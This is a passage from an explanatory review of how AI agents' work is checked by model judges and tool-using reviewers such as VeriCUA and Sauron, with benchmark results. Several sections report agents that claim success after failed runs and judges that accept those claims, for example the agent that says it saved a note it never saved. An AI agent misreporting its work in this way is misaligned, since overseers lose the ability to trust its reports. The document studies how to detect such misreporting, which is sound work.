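*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), an older and much larger test, collected 1,302 runs by four models on five sets of web tasks. An expert reviewed each run for success, side effects and needless repetition. The rule-based checks that came with the tasks tended to miss successes. According to Rosset and colleagues' summary, none of the model judges exceeded 70% precision, which means that at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures according to the experts.

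Rosset and colleagues had one of their experts re-examine 30 runs that were labeled as successes and in which the agent had stopped by itself. The expert considered eight of them failures. In one, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a screenshot of a desktop computer, but it chose one with a screenshot of a phone.

With only 30 runs, the share of wrong success labels could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%. The expert also applied the stricter rules of the Universal Verifier's own team, and nobody checked the runs labelled as failures in the same way. If these doubts are justified, the benchmark favours lenient judges, because it marks a judge wrong for rejecting a failed run that was mislabelled as a success.

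The set also contains many easy cases. In 707 of the runs, the agent ran out of steps before it finished, and the experts labelled 94% of those as failures. A judge could get most of them right just by noticing that the run had been cut short.

### Why do judges accept unfinished tasks?

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a test with more careful labels. It has 1,019 runs on websites, Android phones, and Windows and Ubuntu computers. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled the quarter of runs on which the three disagreed. A harder subset has 284 runs, mostly ones that caused disagreement.

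The researchers tested 27 judges, five of which are in the table. Each judge received the last five screenshots, along with the text of every action and the reasoning behind it.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 69.8% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 12.2% | 66.3% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 7.8% | 30.2% | 22.7% |
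| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 31.0% | 90.7% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 99.8% | 53.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge, at 89.7% on the full set and 69.7% on the hard set. About 70% of the hard runs are failures, so a judge that rejected everything would score about the same. Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one.

GPT-5.2 is one of the few strict judges. It accepted few failures and rejected 27% of the successes. The Universal Verifier runs on GPT-5.2 and had similar results, so some of its strictness may come from the model.

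#### The text outweighs the screenshots

Sun, Cheng and colleagues removed parts of the record to find out what the judges relied on. Removing the text of the actions and reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Choosing different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5% to 7% of the verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness.

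The text contains useful evidence, such as what the agent typed on pages that the last five screenshots don't show. But it is the agent's own account, which helps explain why judges so often accept an unfinished task when the agent confidently claims success. In one run, the agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the visible data weren't all zero. The judges' instructions already warned that the record might wrongly claim success and that a listed action might not have worked, so a warning alone isn't enough.

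Giving the judges more of the latest screenshots didn't help either. As the number rose from one to 16, accuracy varied by two or three points with no clear trend. The experiment selected screenshots mostly by their position in the run, not by their relevance to a criterion, so this result isn't evidence against the Universal Verifier's approach.

A judge that sees only the last few screenshots should do worst on long runs. On OSWorld, a separate set of desktop tasks, eight judges taken together accepted 37% of failed runs with more than 16 steps, compared with 20% of shorter failed runs. OSWorld's own programs labeled the runs as successes or failures and sometimes make mistakes, but the increase fits the idea that judges often can't confirm what happened earlier from the last five screenshots.

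Small audits can make such judges look safer than they are. The judge in *ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the final state of the screen satisfies the task, and human annotators agreed with it on 87 of 100 runs. The sample appears to contain only runs that the judge had accepted. If so, the annotators considered about 13% of the accepted runs bad, but the audit can't show what share of all bad runs the judge accepted.

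#### Training a judge to doubt

Sun, Cheng and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, on about 97,000 example judgments, keeping only runs on which several strong judges had agreed almost unanimously. They then trained it further on cases it could get right but often didn't, mostly failures that looked like successes. The share of failures it accepted fell from 40% to 14%, but the share of successes it accepted also fell, from 99% to 87%.

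The second round of training mainly made the model stricter and hardly improved its ability to tell good runs from bad. On the hard runs, it still accepted 42% of the failures. Its main advantage is that judging all 1,019 runs costs $1.36, compared with $86 for Claude Opus 4.8.

### When the record is a list of tool calls

Many agents work by calling functions, or tools, that a program provides, instead of using a screen. An agent for the clinic might call one tool to find free slots, another to reserve one and a third to send the confirmation. The record is then a short list of calls, so a judge can read all of it at once.

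Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, tested six judges on 3,808 artificial tasks of this kind. Each task came in an easy, a medium and a hard version, with vaguer wording at each level but the same correct calls. The judge marked four things with 0, 0.5 or 1: the choice of tools, their inputs, their order, and whether the calls covered the request. A program marked the same things by comparing the calls with the correct ones. For each mark,

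agreement = 1 − |program's mark − judge's mark|

When the judges had no correct answer to consult, most results on the hard tasks were between 77% and 82%. For any one worker model, the six judges' results were within about four points of each other, although the judges ranged from a 20B open model to GPT-5.4. The researchers conclude that task difficulty sets a limit that a more capable judge can't exceed.

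The way agreement is measured may explain part of this ceiling. If a judge always gives full marks, the formula reduces to the program's mark, and the judge's agreement equals the worker's average score. So a judge that detects nothing can reach 80% if the worker is good enough. The instructions encouraged full marks by making them the default. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to 0.5, agreement rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest worker models but by no more than one point for the other three.

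#### Does the correct answer help?

A known solution improved GPT-4's grading of mathematics in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, but showing judges the correct tool calls had mixed effects. It raised the agreement of QwQ 32B and GPT-OSS 120B with the program but, averaged over all tasks, lowered GPT-5.4's by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. The researchers attribute the declines to these two judges treating the order of calls in the reference as the only valid one and marking down other orders that would have worked. The clinic's agent, for example, can look up the patient and the free slots in either order.

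That explanation is not entirely convincing, because the program also takes off marks when the calls come in a different order. A control experiment adds to the doubt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement on one worker's hard tasks was 84.6% without a reference, and 78.9% with either the right reference or one from an unrelated task. If the judge had been following the order in the reference, the wrong one should have lowered agreement much more. Having any reference seems to have changed how Gemini marked, regardless of what the reference contained.

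## What is gained when the reviewer inspects the finished work itself?

Suppose a receptionist asks an agent to save the note "Order flu vaccines" on the clinic's phone. The agent opens the notes app, types the text and reports that it has saved the note. The last screenshot shows the text, but the agent never pressed "Save", and the app discards the note when it closes. The recording looks like a success, so the failure is visible only in the app's stored data.

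Even the Universal Verifier, which searches all the screenshots for evidence, might accept this run, because no screenshot shows what the app stored. A reviewer needs access to the phone to check that.

### How VeriCUA collects evidence

*VeriCUA*, which researchers at Google and the University of Hong Kong published in October 2026, describes a reviewer with this kind of access. It starts work after the agent has finished. It can take new screenshots, read files and query databases, but it can't change anything. A review has five steps:

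1. The reviewer inspects the application. For the note, it finds out which notes app the phone has and where the app stores its data.
2. It writes a list of requirements and marks each one as mandatory or optional. The mandatory ones must follow from the request. Here, a new note must exist in storage, and it must contain the text "Order flu vaccines".
3. It chooses checks for the requirements that are still open, such as a database query or a closer look at a screenshot. The result of one check helps it choose the next.
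4. It writes down what each result implies for a requirement and cites the check that produced it. The program that runs the checks rejects any finding that cites a check that never ran.
5. Fixed rules combine the findings and mark each requirement as met, unmet or unknown.

The run succeeds if all mandatory requirements are met and fails if any is unmet. If some are unknown and none is unmet, the reviewer abstains.

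The first step helps the reviewer look in the right place without adding demands that the user never made. The reviewer treats a storage folder it finds only as a place to search, so a note that the app saved in another folder still counts. This avoids one of the mistakes made by reviewers of web pages, which was rejecting working features for having unexpected names.

#### Attested and asserted evidence

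VeriCUA distinguishes attested evidence, which is an observation of the state of the work, from asserted evidence, which records what the worker intended or claimed. The reviewer also notes whether an observation comes from stored data or from something temporary, such as the current screen.

| Evidence about the note | Class | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message that it saved the note | Asserted | Nothing alone, but it suggests what to check |
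| A screenshot from just before the agent acted | Asserted | What the agent was about to do |
| The current screen with the text on it | Attested, temporary | The text is on the screen |
| A query of the app's database | Attested, stored | Whether the app saved the note |

An assertion alone can never mark a requirement as met, because the agent could make the same claim after a failed run.

When the reviewer has access to the machine, it can mark a requirement as met after one attested observation of stored data, but it needs evidence from two separate checks to mark a requirement as unmet. The stricter standard makes sense because a reviewer that finds nothing may have searched in the wrong place, a possibility that finding the data rules out.

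In the example, the reviewer cannot tell from the text on the screen whether the note is in storage. It queries the app's database and finds no new note. It then reads the app's list of saved notes by another route and doesn't find the note there either. Because the two checks agree, the reviewer marks the requirement as unmet and fails the run, whatever the agent reported. If it could make only the first check, it would leave the requirement as unknown and abstain.

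Because this reviewer only reads, it can't run tests that change the data. It could confirm that the clinic's database holds a booking, but it couldn't make a second booking for the same slot to see whether the form prevents it. A team would have to run that test on a copy of the data.

### Does it accept fewer failures?

The researchers tested VeriCUA on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and tasks in scientific software (ScienceBoard). They compared it with two other judges. One was given only the request and the final screenshot. The other wrote a script to inspect the machine and ran it once. All three judges and the agents that carried out the tasks used Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows the share of failed runs that each judge accepted.

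| Judge | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot only | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| Script written by a model | 16.9% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |

The AndroidWorld result is the least certain. An appendix lists three false acceptances among 41 failures, which is 7.3% rather than the published 7.7%. The other published rates imply that the screenshot judge accepted six, and a difference of three runs could easily be due to chance. The differences on OSWorld and ScienceBoard, which had about 200 and 130 failures, are too large to be due to chance.

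VeriCUA achieved this gain without rejecting many more good runs. It accepted a larger share of successful runs than the screenshot judge on AndroidWorld (87.9% against 69.7%), a slightly smaller share on OSWorld (71.3% against 75.0%) and the same share on ScienceBoard (60%).

Agents often end a failed run by reporting success. VeriCUA rejected about 80% of these false reports, more than either of the other judges. In one case, the user wanted one video, but the agent recorded three. Both other judges accepted the run, although the phone's list of media files showed the extra videos.

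#### What happens to the undecided cases?

VeriCUA left 18% of runs undecided on AndroidWorld, 22% on OSWorld and 30% on ScienceBoard. The paper counts these as rejections in the rates above, which hides the difference between rejecting a run and leaving it undecided. The table below separates the two, with combined counts for all three sets calculated from the published rates.

| Reference label | Accepted | Rejected | Undecided | Total |
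|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 167 | 7 | 59 | 233 |
| Failure | 38 | 250 | 83 | 371 |

VeriCUA rejected only about seven of the 233 successes outright. Nearly all the others it failed to accept were undecided, so a team that sent every undecided run back to the agent would repeat 59 tasks that had already succeeded.

If a person settled the undecided runs instead, they would have to look at 142 of the 604, a little under a quarter. Even then, 38 of the 205 runs that VeriCUA accepted would be failures according to the labels. Abstention keeps doubtful runs from being accepted, but it doesn't help when the reviewer confidently misjudges the evidence.

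Adding a different kind of review can reduce the number of undecided cases. In another phone test, which included many difficult runs, the researchers combined three reviews and left a run undecided whenever two reviews reached conflicting verdicts. This settled 78% of the runs. Adding a review that also used screenshots raised the share to 87%, while the number of false acceptances stayed at two.

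#### Is access to the machine enough?

Full access to the machine does not seem to be enough to make acceptance checks reliable. Model-written scripts had that access, yet they accepted almost as many failures as the judge that saw one screenshot. On ScienceBoard, some scripts looked for the result in the wrong place because the model had written them without first inspecting the application.

The researchers also tested VeriCUA on AndroidWorld without access to stored data, so it had to rely on the screen. It again accepted three of the 41 failures, but it decided only 45% of cases, down from 82%, and accepted only 57.6% of successes, down from 87.9%. Stored data therefore helped it settle more cases, while the low rate of false acceptance probably came from the rules about evidence. A reviewer that can't see the database can still avoid accepting the unsaved note, but it will also leave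 many properly saved notes undecided.

Inspecting the finished work takes extra time and money. On AndroidWorld, a review used about 39,000 tokens and took 97 seconds, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the script. On recorded runs, VeriCUA used three to four times as many tokens as three simpler judges combined in one test, and about ten times as many in another. The extra time and expense may be acceptable for approving a booking system, but not for checking every note a receptionist dictates.

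#### Errors in the reference labels

The labels in these tests come from the benchmarks' own programs, which also make mistakes. According to the paper, about 18 of the 28 failures that VeriCUA accepted on OSWorld were successes that the official program had mislabeled. Correcting only those 18 labels would lower VeriCUA's false acceptance rate from 13.9% to about 5%. The screenshot judge's rate would then be between 21% and 31%, depending on how many of those 18 runs it had accepted.

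A more systematic check for label errors covered 814 recorded runs. VeriCUA contradicted the label in 81 of them. A model from a different family then judged these 81 runs without seeing either verdict. It agreed with VeriCUA in 51 cases and with the label in 20, and gave no definite verdict on the other ten. A second model gave a verdict in 51 cases and agreed with VeriCUA in 34 of them.

So the labels contain errors, but the size of the correction depends on the judgment of other models. The audit also covered only runs where VeriCUA and the official program disagreed, so it did not recheck runs where both made the same mistake.

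### What remains when there is only a recording?

Often the machine is gone by the time of review, and only the screenshots and the list of actions remain. VeriCUA can search these as well. In the tests on recordings, when this evidence doesn't settle the question, VeriCUA uses the verdict a model gave before the search, so it always returns an answer.

On the 1,019 runs of *OSReward*, described in the previous section, this search hardly helped overall. VeriCUA was right in 87.2% of cases, compared with 87.0% for the same Gemini model when it judged each run in a single call with OSReward's own instructions. Claude Opus 4.8, also using a single call, did better than both.

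VeriCUA did better on the 284 hard runs, where accuracy rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. But balanced accuracy rose by only three points, to 68.3%. The reviewer became stricter more than it became better at telling successes from failures. Since about 70% of the hard runs are failures, these figures imply that it went from accepting about 56% of failures to 26%, and from accepting about 86% of successes to 63%.

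On WebArena, a set of web tasks, VeriCUA could decide only 33% of the runs from screenshots alone, but 75% when the recording also included the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the elements on a page. Accuracy stayed at 80% because the fallback was about as accurate on the additional cases. Teams that want to review their agents' work later would do well to record this text along with the screenshots.

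### Checking each claim against its source

Even a reviewer that inspects the right file can misread it. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) therefore split the review between several model calls in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*. Their system, Sauron, reviews the work of AI personal assistants and can consult both the final state (files and stored data) and the trajectory.

In one example, a user asks an assistant to track February spending and update a savings report. The assistant replies only that it has updated the report. One of the 30 criteria requires the Amazon total in the report to match the account data. An investigating model finds an error, which requires comparing the $1,147 in the saved report with the $1,832.48 total that the trajectory shows the assistant had retrieved.

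Before the investigator can give a verdict, it must submit each claim with the exact location of its evidence. Sauron then retrieves that passage again. A program checks exact values, and a separate model call checks claims that need interpretation. That call receives only the claim and the passage, so the investigator's earlier reasoning can't influence it. A final check determines whether the verified claims support the proposed verdict.

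Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs by an assistant based on Claude Opus 4.8, for which people had marked 2,586 criteria as met or unmet. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the reviewing model, Sauron caught 97% of the unmet criteria, and 94% of the criteria it marked as unmet were in fact unmet, for an F1 of 0.96. Gandalf, a reviewer that inspects files but not the trajectory, reached 0.92, and Autorubric, which reads only the assistant's answer, reached 0.65.

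Sauron disagreed with people on only 65 criteria. It read the criterion more strictly than they did in 48 of these cases, and all but three of the disagreements were about what the criterion meant, not about the evidence. But each run had about 26 criteria, so if the disagreements were independent, only about half the runs would have none.

#### Actions that change nothing

The researchers then planted faults in other runs and paired each faulty run with a clean one, making 637 pairs. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Sol. Autorubric and Gandalf don't normally receive the trajectory, so the researchers gave them all of it for this comparison. Archipelago ran without it.

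| Reviewer | Faulty runs detected | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, with the trajectory | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, with the trajectory | 74% | 7% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% |
| Archipelago, comparing stored data before and after | 58% | 50% |

In one type of fault, as with the unsaved note, an action appears to work but leaves the stored data unchanged. Sauron caught every fault of this type and flagged none of the clean runs. Gandalf could see both the data and the trajectory, yet it flagged the clean runs more often than the faulty ones. Archipelago also separated the faulty runs from the clean ones perfectly, because comparing the data before and after shows that nothing changed, but it did badly on most other faults.

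A reviewer can have all the evidence and still fail to compare the two pieces that matter. A simple program may be enough for a check this specific. For example, it can compare the list of notes before and after the run to check whether an agent saved a note.

Sanayei and colleagues also removed parts of Sauron to see how much each contributes. Without the trajectory, F1 on a smaller test fell by 0.15. Without the separate checking of claims, it fell by only 0.03, and the review cost 40% less. Access to both sources therefore made a larger difference in this test than the separate check, which may still be worth its cost where one false acceptance is expensive.

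The 97% warrants caution because Scale AI, which employs most of the researchers, supplied the runs, and the researchers planted the faults themselves. Sauron scored much lower in a test with real errors in recorded runs. It located 73% of the errors in one group of tasks and 43% in a group of software repairs, and named both the place and the type of error in only 44% and 10% of cases, respectively. In this test, Sauron had to give more than a verdict and had no access to the final state, so the drop doesn't translate directly into a false acceptance rate.

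Sauron also has no third verdict, so a criterion counts as unmet if the investigator runs out of budget before settling it. This is safe when the verdict is used as a training reward, because the agent gets no reward without evidence. In an acceptance check, however, it could send a worker model looking for a fault that nobody has found. VeriCUA can abstain, which would show the team that the evidence is missing.

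### Do tools always help a judge?

VeriCUA and Sauron combine tools with elaborate rules. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of tools more directly by having the same model judge the same runs with and without tools. The test has 155 tasks and 516 runs, in which agents searched the web, changed files and databases, or edited office documents. For all but the web searches, the researchers repeated the agent's recorded actions to recreate the final state, which the judge could then inspect.

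The table gives F1 scores for two models.

| Task | GPT-5 mini, without → with tools | DeepSeek V3.2, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Presentations | 45.1 → 76.3 | 58.4 → 83.1 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 → 81.9 | 70.1 → 79.7 |
| Files and folders | 60.4 → 67.5 | 60.3 → 72.6 |
| Postgres databases | 65.5 → 67.3 | 66.3 → 72.7 |
| All seven groups | 59.0 → 72.4 | 64.5 → 77.3 |

Tools helped in every group, most with presentations, where the exact position or format of an element can decide whether the task succeeded. Surprisingly, they helped least with databases. A database query gives a precise answer, but the judge still has to think of the right query. A judge that confirms that a booking exists may never check whether the agent deleted another one.

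The scores are less informative about false acceptance. In a set with equal numbers of successes and failures, a judge that accepted everything would have an F1 of 67 if success is the positive class. GPT-5 mini scored below that without tools and only moderately above it with them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them, so a strong model can also make up for missing tools.

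More reasoning did not reliably improve tool use. GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 with medium reasoning and 73.8 with high reasoning, and DeepSeek did about equally well with reasoning on or off. Adding screenshots to a text description of the screen helped with spreadsheets but not with every type of document. Allowing the judge more steps, however, improved results in all the groups that Shi and colleagues tried.

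#### When running the code makes the judge worse

An earlier experiment found clearer cases in which tools failed. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges tools for searching the web, running code and checking calculations. A model first decided which tools would be useful. The judge then chose the better of two answers, so the results apply to comparison rather than acceptance.

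The largest gain was on 310 difficult programming problems. Judges without tools chose the correct program 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With tools, the best judge reached about 72%. The correct programs came from an existing collection and GPT-4 had written the wrong ones, so the judges may have preferred GPT-4's style. Running the programs largely removed that preference.

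On simple programming tasks, judges based on GPT-4 models were right more than 97% of the time without tools, but their accuracy fell by up to nine points when they could run code. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the tool added noise to verdicts that were already accurate. A faulty test can also make a correct program fail, as probably happened in Jin and Chen's experiment.

For long factual answers, the benefit of web search depended on the prompt. With a simple prompt, search raised GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 63% to 81%. With a detailed prompt that told the judge to write its own answer first, accuracy was 78% without search, and search added two points. On hard mathematics, the detailed prompt without tools was more accurate than every version with tools.

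The researchers also examined 30 cases in which the judge with tools had chosen wrongly. In nine, it had used the wrong tool, such as checking facts when the question was whether an answer was safe. In 18, including some of those nine, it was wrong both with and without tools. These judges used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models are probably better at choosing a tool. But the pattern on simple code is a good reason to test a judge before and after giving it tools.

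### Making the reviewer trace the code

Sometimes a reviewer can open every file in a project but can't run the program, because installing everything it needs is too slow or too risky. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested whether a stricter way of reading the code can make up for not running it. Their reviewer compares two code changes for the same problem and decides whether both would give the same test results.

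In the ordinary version, the reviewer explores the files, explains its thinking freely and answers yes or no. In the stricter version, it must fill in a template:

1. It states what each change does and what the tests check.
2. For each test, it traces the code and predicts whether the test will pass with each change.
3. If the results differ, it names a test that shows the difference.
4. It draws its conclusion from these steps.

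One pair of changes to Django, a widely used Python framework, shows why the tracing matters. Both were meant to print the last two digits of a year, and one called `format()`. The ordinary reviewer assumed this was Python's built-in function and judged the changes equivalent. With the template, the reviewer looked up the definition and found that the same file defines its own `format()`, which expects a full date, so the change that called it would crash.

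Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed 170 difficult pairs. Its accuracy rose from 78.2% with free reasoning to 88.8% with the template, but it needed almost three times as many steps. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, as the number of equivalent pairs it wrongly called different fell from 22 to 7 out of 100. False acceptances, where it called differing pairs equivalent, fell only from 15 to 12 out of 70.

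In a second test, which is closer to an acceptance check, the reviewer compared each of 200 changes written by an agent with the correct change for the same problem. The reviewer could also read the tests.

| How the reviewer worked | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, sees only the problem and the changes | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Explores the project, reasons freely | 84.5% | 87.0% |
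| Explores the project, fills in the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Letting Opus explore the project added only one point until it also had to account for what it found. But the 93% figure depends on having a correct change to compare with, which most teams don't have when they review new work, so it is better evidence about grading work on problems with known solutions than about deciding whether to merge a new change.

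The reviewer still made some errors when using the template. It sometimes assumed what a function does despite the instruction to trace it, or guessed how an outside library behaves from its name. At other times it found a real difference but dismissed it as irrelevant, much as early versions of Anthropic's application reviewer excused the faults they found.

Ugare and Chandra found no clear benefit for Sonnet 4.5 on two other tasks. On 15 questions about code, its accuracy was 84.2% with free reasoning and 84.8% with the template. When it had to find the lines responsible for a bug, its first guess covered all of them in 20.0% of cases with free reasoning and 16.7% with the template. A long trace can also make a wrong answer look better supported. On one question, Opus carefully traced five functions but missed later code that already dealt with the problem.

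#### Taking the final decision away from the model

A template still depends on the model to fill it in honestly and to decide when the evidence is sufficient. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives those decisions to an ordinary program. The model chooses what to investigate and submits its findings. The program grades each finding and rejects a verdict if a required part is missing or the verdict contradicts the recorded findings.

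The grades resemble the distinction between asserted and attested evidence. A finding with no source gets a low grade, and one that cites an existing line of code gets a higher one. Only a result that the program has reproduced by running the code gets the highest grade, so a model's written claim that it reproduced a crash does not qualify.

The researchers tested this method on code changes without running the code, and it did better than both a plain agent and Ugare and Chandra's template. With GLM-5, an open model, F1 for rejecting bad changes more than doubled, from 0.256 with the plain agent to 0.543, but that is still too low to rely on the reviewer alone. The program can confirm that a cited line exists, but not that the model has interpreted it correctly. Sauron's separate check of interpretations is meant to address this problem.

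When He, Wang and colleagues let the reviewer run code, it could prove some of its findings. It investigated 475 warnings that a program might crash by using a missing value, and found an input that reproduced the error for 293 of them. A similar agent without the grading rules did so for 253. A developer can rerun each input without trusting the model's explanation. The reviewer's other 182 warnings remain unresolved, because failing to trigger a crash doesn't show that the code is safe.

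## Does it help to use a different model, or several?

Many companies have a coding agent review the code it wrote. A team that wants a more independent check can start a fresh session with the same model, use a model from another developer, or let several models vote.

| Arrangement | What it could fix | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh session | The conversation that produced the form can't influence the review | The model has the same gaps in its knowledge as before |
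| Model from another developer | The reviewer has no work of its own to favour and may notice other faults | Models with similar training may miss the same faults |
| Panel that votes | One judge's odd verdict no longer decides the outcome | No vote can reveal a fault that every judge misses |

### A fresh session with the same model

When a team asks an agent whether the form it has just built is correct, the form is part of the agent's own side of the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes the agent's judgment. Models wrote fixes for bugs from SWE-bench and rated each fix's correctness from 0 to 10, either in the same response, in a later turn, or in a new conversation where the user supplied the fix.

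The researchers measured how often a fix that passed the tests got a higher rating than one that failed. It was 99% in a new conversation, 92% in a later turn and 89% in the same response. Under the normal-distribution model described earlier for code judges, the best possible balanced accuracy would fall from 95% in a new conversation to 84% in a later turn and 81% in the same response. The 99% is surprisingly high for judges that only read code, so the drop is more informative than the starting point. Ratings of wrong fixes rose more than ratings of correct ones, which is the worst pattern for an acceptance check.

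A second experiment found a much smaller benefit from reviewing in a fresh session. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Reviewers had to list the errors. Claude's F1 was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude also didn't see the original request in the fresh session, so the comparison changed two things at once.

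The discrepancy may be because Claude had planted Song's errors in separate sessions, so they were not mistakes it had made while writing and might defend. A second review in the original session had an F1 of 21.7%, clearly worse than a fresh review. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), reaches the same conclusion and estimates that a fresh review uses about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 for a typical session that produces the work. A fresh review uses so few tokens that it is worth running even if the benefit is uncertain.

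### Do models prefer their own work?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output over another model's. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng described it in an early study of news summaries, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), and linked it to models' ability to recognise their own text. But a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality.

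With code, tests can settle which answer is better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models compare their own answers, including short Python programs, with those of seven other models. Models that wrote better programs also judged programs better (correlation 0.90). When only one of the two programs was correct and the largest models preferred their own, their own was usually the correct one. But when their own was the wrong one, they still chose it in roughly 50% to 75% of cases.

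Even that doesn't prove favouritism, because a model that can't solve a problem may also be bad at judging solutions to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem:

excess self-preference = P(prefers its own wrong answer) − P(prefers another model's wrong answer)

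In both cases, the alternative is the same better answer. The table shows some of the results for Python programs.

| Judge | Prefers its own wrong program | Excess self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.7% | 9.0 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.0% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15.3% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.1% | −0.4 points |

The smallest Qwen model chose its own wrong program half the time, but it was just as likely to choose another model's wrong program. Across all the tasks, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after correcting for this. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with news summaries, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior summaries. Several larger models still showed a small preference for their own work, including on code.

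Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found mixed effects after applying their correction. Both studies used older models as judges and had them choose between two answers.

For single programs, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* defines a bias coefficient, the average difference between the judge's verdict and the test result, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. In terms of error rates, this is

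bias = share of bad work × false acceptance rate − share of good work × false rejection rate

The bias coefficient can differ between workers even when the judge favours neither. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of all bad programs and rejects 10% of all good ones, whoever wrote them. Its coefficient is −0.04 for a worker that succeeds 80% of the time and +0.08 for one that succeeds 40% of the time. A team that suspects self-preference can check by comparing how often the judge accepts bad programs it wrote with how often it accepts bad programs from other models, preferably on the same tasks.

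### A reviewer from another developer

If self-preference is usually small, the reviewer's ability may matter more than which company developed it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed their own and each other's solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code. It returned either the original program or a corrected version, and hidden tests checked the result.

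| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 |

GPT-5.5's work improved whether GPT-5.5 or Claude reviewed it. Claude's reviews had a six-task advantage, but that could be chance. Claude's work got worse when GPT-5.5 reviewed it. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for finding a median with one that failed.

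These results don't show how well either model detects bad work. Claude solved 106 problems alone, so a reviewer that ignored GPT-5.5's draft and wrote its own solution would have done slightly better than the 104 in the table. At least one of the fixes only removed formatting marks that kept the evaluation program from reading the code. The prompt also required a complete program every time, which may have encouraged rewriting. Xiang and colleagues suggest first asking the reviewer whether the draft needs changing, which would be closer to an acceptance check.

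Another developer's model can also add false alarms. Song sorted 1,995 false alarms by keyword and attributed 187 to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of those, the reviewer flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent.

### How often do two reviewers miss the same defect?

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of defects, and the team rejects the booking form if either finds one. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of defects. If they fail on exactly the same defects, both miss 30%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Between these extremes, with m as the share each reviewer misses and ρ as the correlation between their errors,

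share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 30% of defects and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, both will miss about 17% of defects (0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21). The second reviewer would still catch over 40% of the defects that the first one missed. But a second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good forms and either one can reject a form, the pair wrongly rejects 19% when their errors are independent.

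Song's experiment planted 150 errors in software and related documents. In their first runs, Claude found 56 of them in fresh sessions and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%) and missed 65. Independent reviewers with the same detection rates would have missed about 54. The difference implies a correlation of roughly 0.3 between the errors the two models missed.

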